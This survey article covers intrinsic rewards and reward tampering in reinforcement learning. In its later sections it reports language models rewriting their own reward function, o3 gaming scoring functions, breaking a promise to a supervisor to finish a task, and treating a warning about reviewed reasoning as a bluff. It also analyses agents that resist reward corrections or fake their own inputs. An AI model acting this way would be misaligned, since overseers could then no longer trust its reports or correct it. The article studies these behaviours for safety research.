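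In a variant with a flock of 100 agents, the followers maximised the empowerment of a single leader. The followers all moved in one direction, and the leader moved against them. They gave up their own freedom of direction to increase the leader's.

These patterns depend on what each agent is trying to control. Shah and colleagues contrast their flock with an earlier model by Henry Charlesworth and Matthew Turner, in which agents tried to maximize the number of different views they could have in the future. Those agents stayed together and moved in the same direction.

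### Survival and gathering without a reward for either

Across these simulated worlds, agents protected themselves and gathered resources although nobody rewarded them for either. The evidence for self-preservation is broader, because it appeared both in agents that planned with a perfect simulator and in agents that learned by trial and error. Self-preservation also occurs without empowerment. The agents of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, which maximise the variety of their future actions, avoid death for the similar reason that a dead agent has no more actions to vary. Theorems on power-seeking extend a related argument to agents with many other goals.

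An empowerment-seeking agent benefits from survival only if death ends its control. If dying returned it to a starting point with plenty of options, it would have less reason to avoid death. Whether it gathers resources depends even more on the designers' choices. The Crafter agents collected materials when empowerment measured their control over their inventory, but the experiments do not show that they would have done so if it had measured control over something else, such as their position.

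None of these agents had a separate task, so the experiments cannot show how much task performance an agent would give up for more control. There were also no people in the environments, although the linked pendulums show that one agent can gain control at another's expense. Throughout each experiment, the agents pursued empowerment or the variety of skills used to estimate it. Survival and gathering served that objective, and no experiment removed it to test whether those behaviors would continue.

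## How an intrinsic reward displaces the intended task

An agent with both a task reward and an intrinsic reward usually learns from the sum r_ext + β·r_int, and the policy that maximises this sum may not maximise the task reward. In the noisy-TV problem, the agent neglects its task because noise earns intrinsic reward as if it were new. An agent can also neglect its task when the intrinsic reward works as designed and nobody has tampered with it.

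### A prize against a small bonus

Suppose the prize in the maze is worth 10 and ends the episode. Every other step earns a bonus b, which never fades because the maze is endless and always offers something new. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that wanders for ever has a return of

b + 0.99·b + 0.99²·b + … = b/(1 − 0.99) = 100b

On the square next to the prize, the robot can take 10 now or keep wandering for 100b, so wandering is better whenever b exceeds 0.1. The threshold is the same at any distance from the prize, because a robot walking toward it collects the same bonuses as one walking elsewhere until the last step.

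| Bonus per step | Return from wandering for ever | Return from a ten-step route to the prize |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 9.6 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 10.9 |

The threshold is 10·(1 − γ), so an agent that gives more weight to the future is easier to distract. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 lowers the threshold from 0.1 to 0.01. *Goal Hijacking*, an informal post about this problem, points out that a large enough prize would always outweigh the bonuses, which can never add up to more than β·R_max/(1 − γ), where R_max is the largest intrinsic reward for one step. But raising the prize has the same effect on the best policy as lowering β, and designers often don't know the right balance in advance.

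A bonus that fades may still delay the intended task for a long time. If the bonus is 1/√N(s), where N(s) is the number of visits to square s, and the counts carry over between episodes, it falls to 0.1 on the hundredth visit. In a maze of 100 squares, the robot's best policy would be to wander for roughly 10,000 steps, or 100 visits to each square, before taking the prize.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which examines reward functions written by language models, also warns that repeated bonuses can favour longer runs. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone cannot build up this way, but it can still change which route earns the most reward.

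Trained agents have also given up the intended task for an added reward. In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) used a simulated car that had to rock back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to reach a flag. The car lost 1 point per step, and each episode ended at the flag or after 200 steps. When the researchers added a reward for distance from the bottom of the valley, the car climbed further early in training but eventually learned to avoid the flag and collect more of the added reward.

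That reward was a hint designed for the task, but a curiosity reward can have a similar effect. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, built a small grid where an agent earned 1 point for every step it spent at a spot near the top. Objects in a corridor at the bottom changed position every episode, which kept producing novelty rewards. An agent with random network distillation, the bonus based on imitating a fixed random network, earned less task reward than an agent without a bonus.

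### When a means pays better than the end

A reward for useful intermediate states can also keep an agent from its goal. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study agents that maximise a proxy, a reward function that stands in for what people want, in an environment with three states and two actions. The proxy gives some reward for an instrumental goal, which people value only because it leads to a terminal goal.

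| State | True reward | Result of "move" | Result of "stay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | Instrumental goal with probability ε, otherwise no change | No change |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | Terminal goal | No change |
| Terminal goal | M | Common state | Common state |

An agent's score is its average undiscounted reward per step over an endless run. Suppose ε is 0.01 and M is 100. An agent that always moves spends 100 steps on average in the common state, then one step at each goal. It earns 99 points every 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step, which is the best possible score. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal scores −1, the worst possible.

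Suppose the proxy gives 5 points for the instrumental goal instead of −1, with the other rewards unchanged. Always moving earns about 1.03 proxy points per step, but staying at the instrumental goal earns 5. The policy with the highest proxy reward therefore never reaches the terminal goal and gets the worst possible true reward. The same happens whenever the proxy reward for the instrumental goal is above about 0.99, which is less than 1% of the reward for reaching the terminal goal.

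Marklund and colleagues prove a more general result for proxies of the form

proxy = (1 − d)·(true reward) + d·V

V is the value of a state, the future reward an agent can expect from there under the best policy, relative to that policy's long-run average. The number d, between 0 and 1, measures how much the proxy confuses means with ends. For any fixed minimum d, however small, the best policy under the proxy earns −1 per step if M is large enough and ε is small enough. An extended version of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves this for M above 9/d² and ε below d/3. With d = 0.1, the proof requires a prize above 900 and a chance of leaving the common state below 1 in 30 on each step.

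The proof is based on how much time an agent can spend in each state. Average reward is a weighted sum of these fractions of time, so one of three extremes must give the maximum: staying in the common state, staying at the instrumental goal, or going through the full cycle. In the cycle, the agent spends only ε/(1 + 2ε) of its time at the terminal goal, just under 1% in the example. It can spend all its time at the instrumental goal, so a unit of reward there can add about 100 times as much to the average. The instrumental goal also has a high value because it is one step from the terminal goal, so even a small share of V gives it a substantial proxy reward.

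Marklund and colleagues note that their theorem covers only this environment. They expect similar failures where an agent can seldom revisit the most rewarding states but can easily stay in less rewarding states that lead to them. Curiosity and empowerment rewards are not generally mixtures of true reward and value, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. But the calculation with 5 points does not depend on why the instrumental goal earns extra reward, so an empowerment bonus for holding a key could have the same effect if the agent earned it at every step and could rarely reach the prize.

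In an older study from 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games using rewards learned from human feedback. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent had to use a ladder on the way to a key, but it stayed on the top rung, where the learned reward was high. Another agent, in a boat-racing game, earned points for hitting targets along the course, so it drove in circles and hit the same ones repeatedly. A simulated cyclist from 1998 earned reward for moving closer to its goal and learned to ride around it without arriving.

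Human feedback can produce such proxies because people judge a short clip partly by what they expect to happen next. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, describes a remedy that models people's choices as depending partly on the future reward they expect, so that an algorithm can learn reward and value separately. Marklund and colleagues caution that separating the two perfectly may be too difficult, and that even slight mixing can be harmful.

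### Rewards that cancel out

Circling pays if the cyclist gains reward for every approach and loses none for riding away. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of added rewards to the lack of a particular mathematical form. In their method, potential-based shaping, designers give each state a number, its potential Φ(s). The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

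F = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the potential is 0 at the maze entrance and 5 at a junction, and γ is 0.99. Moving from the entrance to the junction earns 4.95. Each further step at the junction brings a penalty of 0.05, and if the robot stays forever, the discounted total of these penalties is also 4.95, which cancels the initial gain. The reward therefore encourages the robot to reach the junction but not to stay there.

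Along any path, the intermediate potentials cancel. After N steps, the discounted total is

γᴺ·Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The robot's later choices cannot affect its starting state s₀. In an endless run, the term for the final state shrinks to zero if the potentials are bounded. In an episode that ends, designers must set the potential of every terminal state to zero, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains. The shaping then changes every policy's return from a given start by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same even if the potentials are poor guesses. The abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations* says that, without more knowledge of the environment, any other change to the reward except positive rescaling may make a worse policy optimal.

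Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with this shaping makes the same updates as an agent without it whose initial estimates of future reward include the potential. The potential therefore works like a first guess about which states are promising, and experience can correct it.

The guarantee covers the best policy, not the one an agent learns, a distinction made in the title of *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026). When Lidayan and colleagues used the car's distance from the valley floor as a potential, the best policy was again to reach the flag, but the shaping did not help the car learn it. They suggest that negative rewards discouraged the car from rolling back down, which it had to do to build up speed.

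### Extending the guarantee to curiosity

Curiosity rewards usually depend on what the agent has seen before, so designers cannot simply write them as a difference between two fixed state potentials. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) notes that neither E3B nor NovelD, two successors to RIDE, has that form, so either may change the best policy.

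Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, convert intrinsic rewards to a potential-based form with a method called PBIM. The agent receives its intrinsic rewards as usual until the last step of the episode, when the method subtracts them all. It enlarges each deduction to offset discounting, so the intrinsic rewards contribute nothing to the return from the start of the episode. However, the agent may learn from these deductions that the end of an episode, where the goal often lies, is bad. To prevent this, a second version also subtracts the average intrinsic reward at each earlier step.

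PBIM preserves the best policy if episodes end and the intrinsic reward for a step doesn't depend on later actions. Prediction error and random network distillation meet the second condition. Forbes and colleagues exclude empowerment because they say it depends on future actions. That objection applies to estimates that use the actions an agent goes on to take, but the exact empowerment of a state depends only on the options available there.

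They tested PBIM in an 8 × 8 grid where the agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The bonus was a weight divided by the number of visits to the current position in that episode, counted separately with and without the key. The table shows the average steps per episode after training. The discount factor was 0.99 with the small bonus and 0.995 with the large one.

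| Reward | Small bonus (weight 0.005) | Large bonus (weight 0.025) |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 35.9 | 634.8 (did not learn the task) |
| Ordinary bonus | 37.3 | 62.0 |
| PBIM | 37.1 | 634.7 (did not learn the task) |
| PBIM, with average subtracted | 36.4 | 51.2 |

When the bonus was large, the agent needed about 1.3 million training steps to learn the task with the better version of PBIM and 6.1 million with the ordinary bonus. When the bonus was small, the agent learned slightly faster without PBIM, in 1.5 million steps rather than 1.7 million. Forbes and colleagues suggest that an agent in an easy environment can learn too early that the intrinsic reward is worthless in the long run.

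In a second test, the agent had to walk along a cliff to a goal. The random network distillation bonus distracted it so much that it never reached the goal, while an agent with the better version of PBIM did as well as one with no bonus. The researchers deliberately chose a bonus that was unhelpful in such a small environment.

PBIM has a serious problem in longer episodes. With γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 from the first of 1,000 steps requires a deduction of about 23,000 on the last. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* that agents with PBIM never scored a point in Montezuma's Revenge, though they ran each version only once. A related method that subtracts each bonus after a fixed delay worked best with a delay of one step, but still scored significantly lower than ordinary random network distillation.

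Their replacement, ADOPS, corrects a bonus only when it would change which actions look best. It estimates future task reward and future intrinsic reward separately. If an action is worse for the task than the current policy's average, the method lowers the bonus until the action also looks worse overall. If an action is at least as good for the task as that average, the method raises the bonus when necessary to keep the action from looking worse overall. The proof that this preserves the best policy assumes that the estimates are accurate and that the learning algorithm does not settle on a policy that changing one action would clearly improve.

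The estimates are poor early in training. A version that phased in the corrections gradually scored highest in Montezuma's Revenge and beat random network distillation over 20 runs of each (p = 0.038). It also let the agent keep receiving intrinsic reward until the end of training.

Lidayan and colleagues object to deducting exploration rewards at the end of each episode, because information gained in one episode can still be useful in the next. They instead base the potential on everything the agent has learned so far. If this potential has an upper limit and never falls during training, its increases eventually stay below any given small amount. From then on, the policy with the highest total reward is at most slightly worse at the task than the best policy.

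They illustrate this with 100 levers, one of which gives 10 points. When the potential was the number of different levers the agent had tried, the agent tried more levers at first and then settled on the right one. When the agent instead received a bonus for variety in its last ten pulls, it kept switching between the right lever and others, which brought more total reward but fewer points. The car also reached the flag sooner when the potential was a smoothed record of its greatest distance from the valley floor so far. But in an endless maze, the number of squares visited has no upper limit, so a potential based on it would not meet the condition.

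### Changing the weight during training

Another repair is to reduce β to zero during training. In the example with a bonus of 0.2, taking the prize becomes the best policy once the weighted bonus falls below 0.1. Designers seldom know this threshold, so the usual guarantee relies on removing the bonus completely. The best policy is then the one for the task alone. The agent may keep habits it learned from the bonus, but it can learn the task policy if enough training remains and it still explores enough.

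Forbes and colleagues tested this approach in Montezuma's Revenge with PIES, a method that Paniz Behboudian and colleagues introduced in 2022. The bonus's weight fell steadily and reached zero halfway through training. The agent did well at first, but its score dropped rapidly as the halfway point approached and never recovered, even though removing the bonus gave it the right objective. Forbes's team attributes the early success to the smaller weight, since a version of their own method that started at half the usual weight also learned faster.

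Chen and colleagues adjust the balance according to the agent's performance. Their method, EIPO, searches for the policy with the most total reward among those that earn as much task reward as the best possible policy. It trains two policies. One maximises task reward alone and serves as a benchmark. The other maximises

r = (1 + α)·r_ext + r_int

If this second policy earns less task reward than the benchmark, α rises and the task reward gets more weight. If it earns more, α falls, but not below zero. With a bonus of 0.2 in the maze, taking the prize becomes the best policy once α exceeds 1.

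The constraint cannot rule out every loss of task reward, because the benchmark is only the best policy found so far in training, not necessarily the best possible one for the task. If neither policy has found the prize, comparing them cannot reveal that the agent is missing it. The method also assumes that the two policies behave similarly, because each learns partly from experience the other has collected.

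Chen and colleagues compared the methods on 61 Atari games, running each method at least five times per game. They estimated the probability that one method would outscore another, averaged over the games. Ordinary random network distillation had a 0.49 probability of beating an agent trained on task reward alone, so the bonus did not help on average. EIPO had a 0.65 probability of beating the task-reward agent and a 0.59 probability of beating a version in which the weight of the bonus declined on a fixed schedule.

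In most games, α rose during training, shifting the balance from exploration towards the task. In Carnival, it fell near the end and the score jumped. A fixed schedule would not have allowed for this difference. The best constant weight found by search did not match EIPO in the games the researchers examined, and a weight that helped in one game could hurt in another.

They looked separately at the games in which random network distillation had beaten the agent without a bonus, to check that EIPO had not reduced exploration. The table gives average scores, normalised by the score of the agent trained on task reward alone.

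| Method | Average normalised score |
|---|---|
| Random network distillation | 384.6 |
| The same, with task rewards rescaled | 427.1 |
| Rescaled, with a declining bonus | 383.8 |
| Rescaled, with separate policies | 1.5 |
| EIPO | 435.6 |

The confidence interval for EIPO ran from 109 to 875, and most of the others were similarly wide, so the table does not show that EIPO explores better than ordinary random network distillation. EIPO helped most in games where the bonus would otherwise do harm. Preliminary tests with the intrinsic curiosity module gave less consistent gains, which may mean that EIPO's settings need adjusting for each kind of bonus. As Forbes and colleagues point out, EIPO also has no theoretical guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

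### Separate policies for exploring and acting

Designers can also train the final policy without the intrinsic reward. A separate policy explores with the bonus, and the final policy learns from the collected experience using only the task reward. The size of β therefore doesn't change which final policy is optimal. Learning that policy requires experience that covers the relevant states and actions, and an algorithm that can learn from another policy's behaviour. For example, if a robot's exploring policy never reaches the prize, its final policy has no experience of reaching it to learn from.

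The low score for separate policies in the table comes from one version of this approach, which Chen and colleagues adapted from work by Lukas Schäfer and others. This version penalised the exploring policy for moving too far from the acting policy. The penalty makes the experience easier to learn from, but it may also have limited exploration, which would explain why the agent did little better than one without a bonus. Across all 61 games, the agent had no advantage over ordinary random network distillation with rescaled task rewards. The result counts against this version but doesn't show that every form of separation fails.

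Separating the exploring policy from the acting policy also does not correct flaws in the exploration reward. Viteri and colleagues showed that several intrinsic rewards can favour a display over an informative inspection. They also give an example with three states, in which one action at the start would reveal an unknown rule of the environment. Every policy that maximises the variety of states visited, averaged over many runs, instead moves to a random state that reveals nothing about the rule and stays there. An acting policy that learned only from such runs could not learn the rule, even though its own reward was correct.

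## Agents that tamper with their own reward signal

An agent tampers with its reward when it interferes with the reward calculation or the information that goes into it. The car that learned to avoid its flag and the agents that kept watching a noisy television did neither. Their rewards were calculated as designed, but were a poor guide to the task. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two forms of tampering. Reward-function tampering changes the program that computes the reward, or the human feedback that trains the program. Input tampering leaves the program intact but gives it false information. For example, a self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to have arrived, and stop driving.

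The maze robot with a bonus for new squares could fail in all these ways. It neglects its task if it wanders forever instead of taking the prize. It tampers with its reward function if it erases its table of visits so that old squares count as new, and with its inputs if it holds pictures of unfamiliar squares in front of its camera.

An agent may have more ways to tamper with an intrinsic reward than with a task reward. A game score usually comes from a program outside the agent's reach, but a curiosity reward depends on a camera, an encoder, a forward model and perhaps a record of visits, all of which the agent's behaviour affects. RIDE prevents one kind of tampering by not letting training for higher reward adjust the encoder, but the others remain possible. Everitt and colleagues point out that if the agent and the reward function share the same observations, the agent has a reason not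 to falsify them, because it would lose information it needs to choose its actions.

Input tampering is also harder to define for an intrinsic reward. Everitt and colleagues define it as changing the relationship between the observations and the relevant features of the world beyond what the designers intended. An agent may turn its camera, for example, but it tampers with its input if it tapes a picture over the lens. A reward for seeing new things does not specify which features are relevant, so the agent can earn as much by putting a new picture on the lens as by entering a new room.

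### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) examined what highly intelligent agents would do if they could rewrite their own observations. They based their agents on AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and plans for the best expected result. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but it helps in studying the limits of what agents could do.

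The delusion box sits between the world and the agent's sensors. At each step, the agent sends an action to the world and a program to the box. The box runs the program on whatever the world sends back, and the agent observes only the result. At first, the box passes everything on unchanged. Ring and Orseau considered four agents that differ in what they maximise.

The reward-seeking agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation. It programs the box to report a reward of 1 at every step. If it would earn an average reward of r̄ without the box, it starts using the box by the time its probability that the box exists exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), which is about 67% when r̄ is 0.5.

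The goal-seeking agent's goal is defined by its observations, and each step of delay halves the value of reaching it. Suppose the agent needs ten steps to reach the goal in the world, but the box can display the right observation in one. The agent then uses the box if it assigns a probability above 1/512 to the box existing.

The prediction-seeking agent receives a reward of 1 for every observation it predicts correctly. It programs the box to show a simple sequence, so it observes that sequence instead of the unpredictable world.

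The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can, and observations it fabricates don't help it do this. If it programs the box to show a red screen, the screen turns red whether there is a maze or a desert behind the box. To learn which is there, the agent has to let the environment's real output through.

Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent "will not consistently use" the box, which allows for occasional use. They argue this for a version that already knows how its environment responds to actions, and they expect a version that has to learn this to behave similarly. They describe their reasoning as arguments rather than proofs.

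In a further setup, the environment can rewrite the agent's code. A reward-seeking agent with a delusion box already gets the maximum reward, so it can only lose if a rewrite stops it from using the box. In a simplified case, its best behaviour is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to preserve its own code. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents face a dilemma because using the box means replacing their observations, which leaves them unable to see threats. The knowledge-seeking agent also has a reason to protect its code, but it learns nothing from survival alone.

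Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may therefore be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. This recommendation addresses only self-deception, and an agent that never deceives itself may still ignore every task people give it.

### Which curiosity rewards resist the box

In Ring and Orseau's model, environments are deterministic, so a surprising observation always rules out at least one possible environment. Orseau's later work also covered random environments, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes two kinds of knowledge-seeking agent from that work. Entropy-seeking agents maximise the surprise of their observations, while information-seeking agents maximise the expected change in their beliefs about which environment they are in. The two objectives coincide in deterministic environments, but in random ones noise distracts the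 entropy-seeking agent.

According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), both agents are asymptotically optimal in deterministic computable environments. This means they eventually do as well, by their own measure, as an agent that knew the environment from the start.

*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration, placed entropy-seeking and information-seeking agents in a grid world next to a square that produced random observations. The entropy-seeking agents stopped exploring and watched the noise, while the information-seeking agent ignored it because watching would not change its beliefs.

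The two objectives correspond to the rewards for surprise and information gain in practical systems. The table extends this comparison to other intrinsic rewards. The comparison is informal because practical agents do not keep track of every possible environment.

| Reward | Most rewarding use of a delusion box | Closest ideal agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Showing random pictures | Entropy-seeking |
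| Information gain, learning progress | None, if the agent measures its learning correctly | Information-seeking |
| Impact | Switching between very different pictures | Reward-seeking |
| Empowerment | Choosing freely among as many pictures as possible | Reward-seeking |

An agent rewarded for prediction error can keep earning reward from the box only if the box has a source of randomness, since the agent's forward model could learn any fixed sequence. An agent rewarded for learning progress resists the box only while its progress is measured correctly. The ideal agent never forgets, but a neural network can, so an agent that could reset its forward model might earn reward for learning the same things again.

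An impact reward such as RIDE does little to prevent this kind of tampering. Its encoder keeps information about whatever the agent's actions influence, which would include pictures the agent chose. The visit count lowers the reward for repeated pictures, but the box can keep supplying new ones.

Empowerment may create the strongest attraction to the box. A screen with 20 black-or-white pixels can show about a million pictures, which would give the agent 20 bits of control, compared with 2 bits for the four moves in the grid. The agent would have to remain able to change the picture, because a box that always showed the same one would reduce its empowerment to zero.

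### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues ask when tampering is an instrumental goal for an agent, meaning that the agent can tamper and that doing so increases its reward. They draw diagrams in which arrows show what can affect what. If no path runs from the agent's actions, through the reward function, to the reward the agent maximises, the agent cannot increase that reward by changing the function. Even when such a path exists, tampering may not increase the reward.

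In one example, an agent in a grid world can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The intended reward at each step is the number of diamonds in the area minus the number of rocks.

In the version for reward-function tampering, two squares hold the reward settings, one for rocks and one for diamonds. Each setting is either +1 or −1, and flips when the agent stands on its square. The function initially rewards rocks instead of diamonds by mistake. If the agent crosses the user's square, the user corrects both settings. An ordinary reward-maximising agent sets both to +1 and collects everything. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, it would receive 3 points per step, although the intended reward is −1.

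In the input-tampering version, the agent sees only four nearby squares, and its reward depends on how many diamonds it sees in the goal area. It can add fake diamonds to its view, like small pictures taped to a camera lens. It gets the most reward by covering its view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

The table shows how several designs would change the best behaviour in these worlds.

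| Design | Best behaviour |
|---|---|
| Judge plans by the current reward function, expecting later actions to follow any new one | Avoids the user and gathers rocks |
| Judge plans by the current reward function, ignoring the effect of changes on later actions | Accepts the correction and gathers diamonds |
| Treat the user's corrections as evidence about the intended reward | Visits the user early, then gathers diamonds |
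| Use the reward function that would have resulted from a fixed, safe policy | Predicts the correction and gathers diamonds |
| Compute reward from the agent's beliefs instead of its latest observation | Gathers real diamonds, given a suitable reward function |

The first two designs develop an idea Schmidhuber proposed in 2007. The agent scores every imagined future with its current reward function, so a plan to flip the settings does not get a higher score. However, an agent that expects its later actions to follow a changed function has a reason to protect the current one, even if it contains a mistake. An agent that ignores how a change would affect its later actions has no reason to resist corrections or to cause changes.

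This second result requires the assumptions that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions and that the reward depends only on the state of the world. The first assumption fails if, for example, an agent could change its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises a related 2016 result by Everitt and other co-workers that self-modification is harmless exactly when an agent evaluates the future with its current utility function.

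The two designs that infer the intended reward let an agent plan for corrections without resisting them. They leave it with an incentive to gather information, which is usually helpful, but Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent might forcefully interrogate the user. An agent that treats corrections as evidence also needs an accurate account of how those corrections, including any it has corrupted, relate to the user's wishes. The design based on a safe policy avoids this problem but may ignore a valid correction that the user would not have made under that policy.

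The last design, which Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012, addresses input tampering by basing reward on the agent's beliefs. An agent that has taped a fake diamond to its lens can still believe that the goal area is empty. This works only if the agent judges its plans with its current model of the world, the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly, and the observations reveal, at least sometimes, whether the task is complete. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* adds that an agent with an inaccurate model has more immediate problems than tampering, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

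Everitt and colleagues leave intrinsic rewards to future work, and some of their assumptions do not hold for these rewards. A curiosity reward depends on the agent's model as well as on the state of the world. If the reward is prediction error, scoring plans with the current forward model would remove the incentive to damage the model, because the damage would not raise a plan's score. This method cannot work for information gain, because information gain consists of changes to the model. Impact and empowerment are easier to adapt, since designers could calculate them from the agent's beliefs about objects instead of its camera images.

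### Does a trained agent seek reward?

The ideal agents compare possible futures and choose the one with the most reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that trained agents need not work this way. His argument concerns policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly to make rewarded actions more likely.

Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The robot may later work out that the button controls its training. If the robot pressed the button, that would train it to press more often, but its past training gives it no particular reason to pursue that. If it has come to pursue clean rooms, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because a robot that spends its time pressing a button stops cleaning.

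Turner also rejects the argument that training must produce reward-seekers because it selects for high reward. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, but it didn't produce people who care mainly about their genetic fitness. Training that selects for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward, such as reaching the bin. He argues that mathematical guarantees of finding the most rewarding policy don't settle the matter either, because they require more exploration than a real agent would survive.

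The objection does not rule out tampering. Turner accepts that AIXI maximises reward by design, and that a robot that happened to press the button early in training would learn to press it again. The robot would only need access to the button while exploring, not a concept of reward. Metoyer's agents fit this account: their success rate collapsed when they gained a free action that restored their reward.

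The objection also applies less to agents that plan. The empowerment-seeking agents in the block world simulated every action and took the one with the highest estimated empowerment. Such an agent would use any device that raised this estimate once its simulator included it, even if nobody had ever rewarded the agent for doing so.

Language models are another difficult case, and Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analysed them. They learn about rewards and grading from text before reinforcement learning begins, so they can reason about reward early in that training. The mechanism Turner describes can then strengthen this reasoning.

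In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues trained language models on tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reports that some of these models then rewrote their own reward function without being trained to do so. This happened in less than 1% of trials, but further training against cheating did not eliminate the behaviour. According to the review, such a sequence of tasks may not arise naturally.

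Cheating is more common in ordinary use. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 model exploited the scoring in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a collection of tasks. The rate was more than 43 times higher on another collection, RE-Bench, perhaps because the model could see the whole scoring function there. On one RE-Bench task, it exploited the scoring in every run. These figures don't establish the model's aim, because a model trying to make a program pass its tests might exploit the same flaw as a model trying to earn reward.

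Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for reward-seeking more directly by changing what models believed about their grader, the automated process that scores their answers. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing tasks by any means while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in the other, these preferences were reversed. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise.

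The table shows how often the models broke it. Both versions come from o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. In 14 coding tests of harmless style choices, the grader's preferences also became more influential during training, while the balance between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed little.

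Training that rewarded cheating had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks until they learned to edit the tests. On short programming problems, one of them shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for its original version. The other shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for its original version.

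This is evidence against the strongest form of Turner's objection, because reinforcement learning made behaviour depend more on beliefs about reward. But the increase was measured in a single training run, and most of the tests used short coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues also note that training on the documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. Moreover, following a grader's preferences is not tampering, and their measure cannot distinguish a model that pursues reward for its own sake from one that pursues it as a means to something else.

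Reading a model's reasoning has not resolved this. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) found that explicit reasoning about grading and oversight became more common during the same o3 training, while successful reward hacking remained very rare in the training environments, as far as they could observe. They consider it hard to tell whether such reasoning reflects a terminal or an instrumental goal. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* questions whether the published transcripts support their interpretation.

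*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* gave models a direct instruction and a hint that a different answer would earn reward. The late version of o3 followed the hint more often than the early version or the released model. It sometimes did so even after being told that people would review its reasoning, and in some cases it concluded that the warning was a bluff. Some readers took this behaviour as a sign that the model wanted reward within the current episode, while others thought it was also consistent with longer-term aims.

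In these experiments, the grader was outside the model, and every model had already been trained on text about reward. An agent trained from scratch on curiosity or empowerment has not seen such text, so the results are weak evidence about whether it would come to represent its reward and pursue it. It could still learn to tamper by accident if exploration led it to an action that raised the signal.

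## Language models that reward themselves

Some training methods compute a language model's reward from its own output, so they don't need an external grader. When a language model learns by reinforcement, the state is the text so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. In mathematics and programming, the reward usually comes from comparing the finished answer with a reference solution or from running tests. Someone has to supply those solutions and tests, which gets harder as models approach expert level.

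Unlike a curiosity reward, which is high where the model still has something to learn, a reward for confidence or agreement is high where the model is already certain. It therefore strengthens answers the model already tends to give.

### Judging its own answers

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, worked with Llama 2 70B, a model from Meta. They first trained it on 3,200 answers written by people and 1,630 examples of grading. A round of self-rewarded training then had four steps:

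1. A separate model, which never changed, wrote new prompts.
2. The model in training wrote four answers to each prompt.
3. It graded each answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5, with points for qualities such as relevance and clarity. The average was the answer's reward.
4. Training made the highest-scoring answer more likely relative to the lowest-scoring one.

Two rounds of training raised the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 9.9% to 20.4%, with GPT-4 as the judge. The model also became better at grading. But it did not improve in mathematics or logical reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues took this as a sign that the training mainly helped it use knowledge it already had.

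The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) warns that a judge that stops improving leads to reward hacking. It describes a successor, Meta-Rewarding, in which the model also grades its own judgments. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addresses the weakness in mathematics by having the model judge each step of a solution.

### Rewarding confidence

Intuitor, the method in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025), rewards a model for being confident in each token it writes. The reward is called self-certainty:

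r = average over tokens of Σ (1/V)·log₂((1/V)/p)

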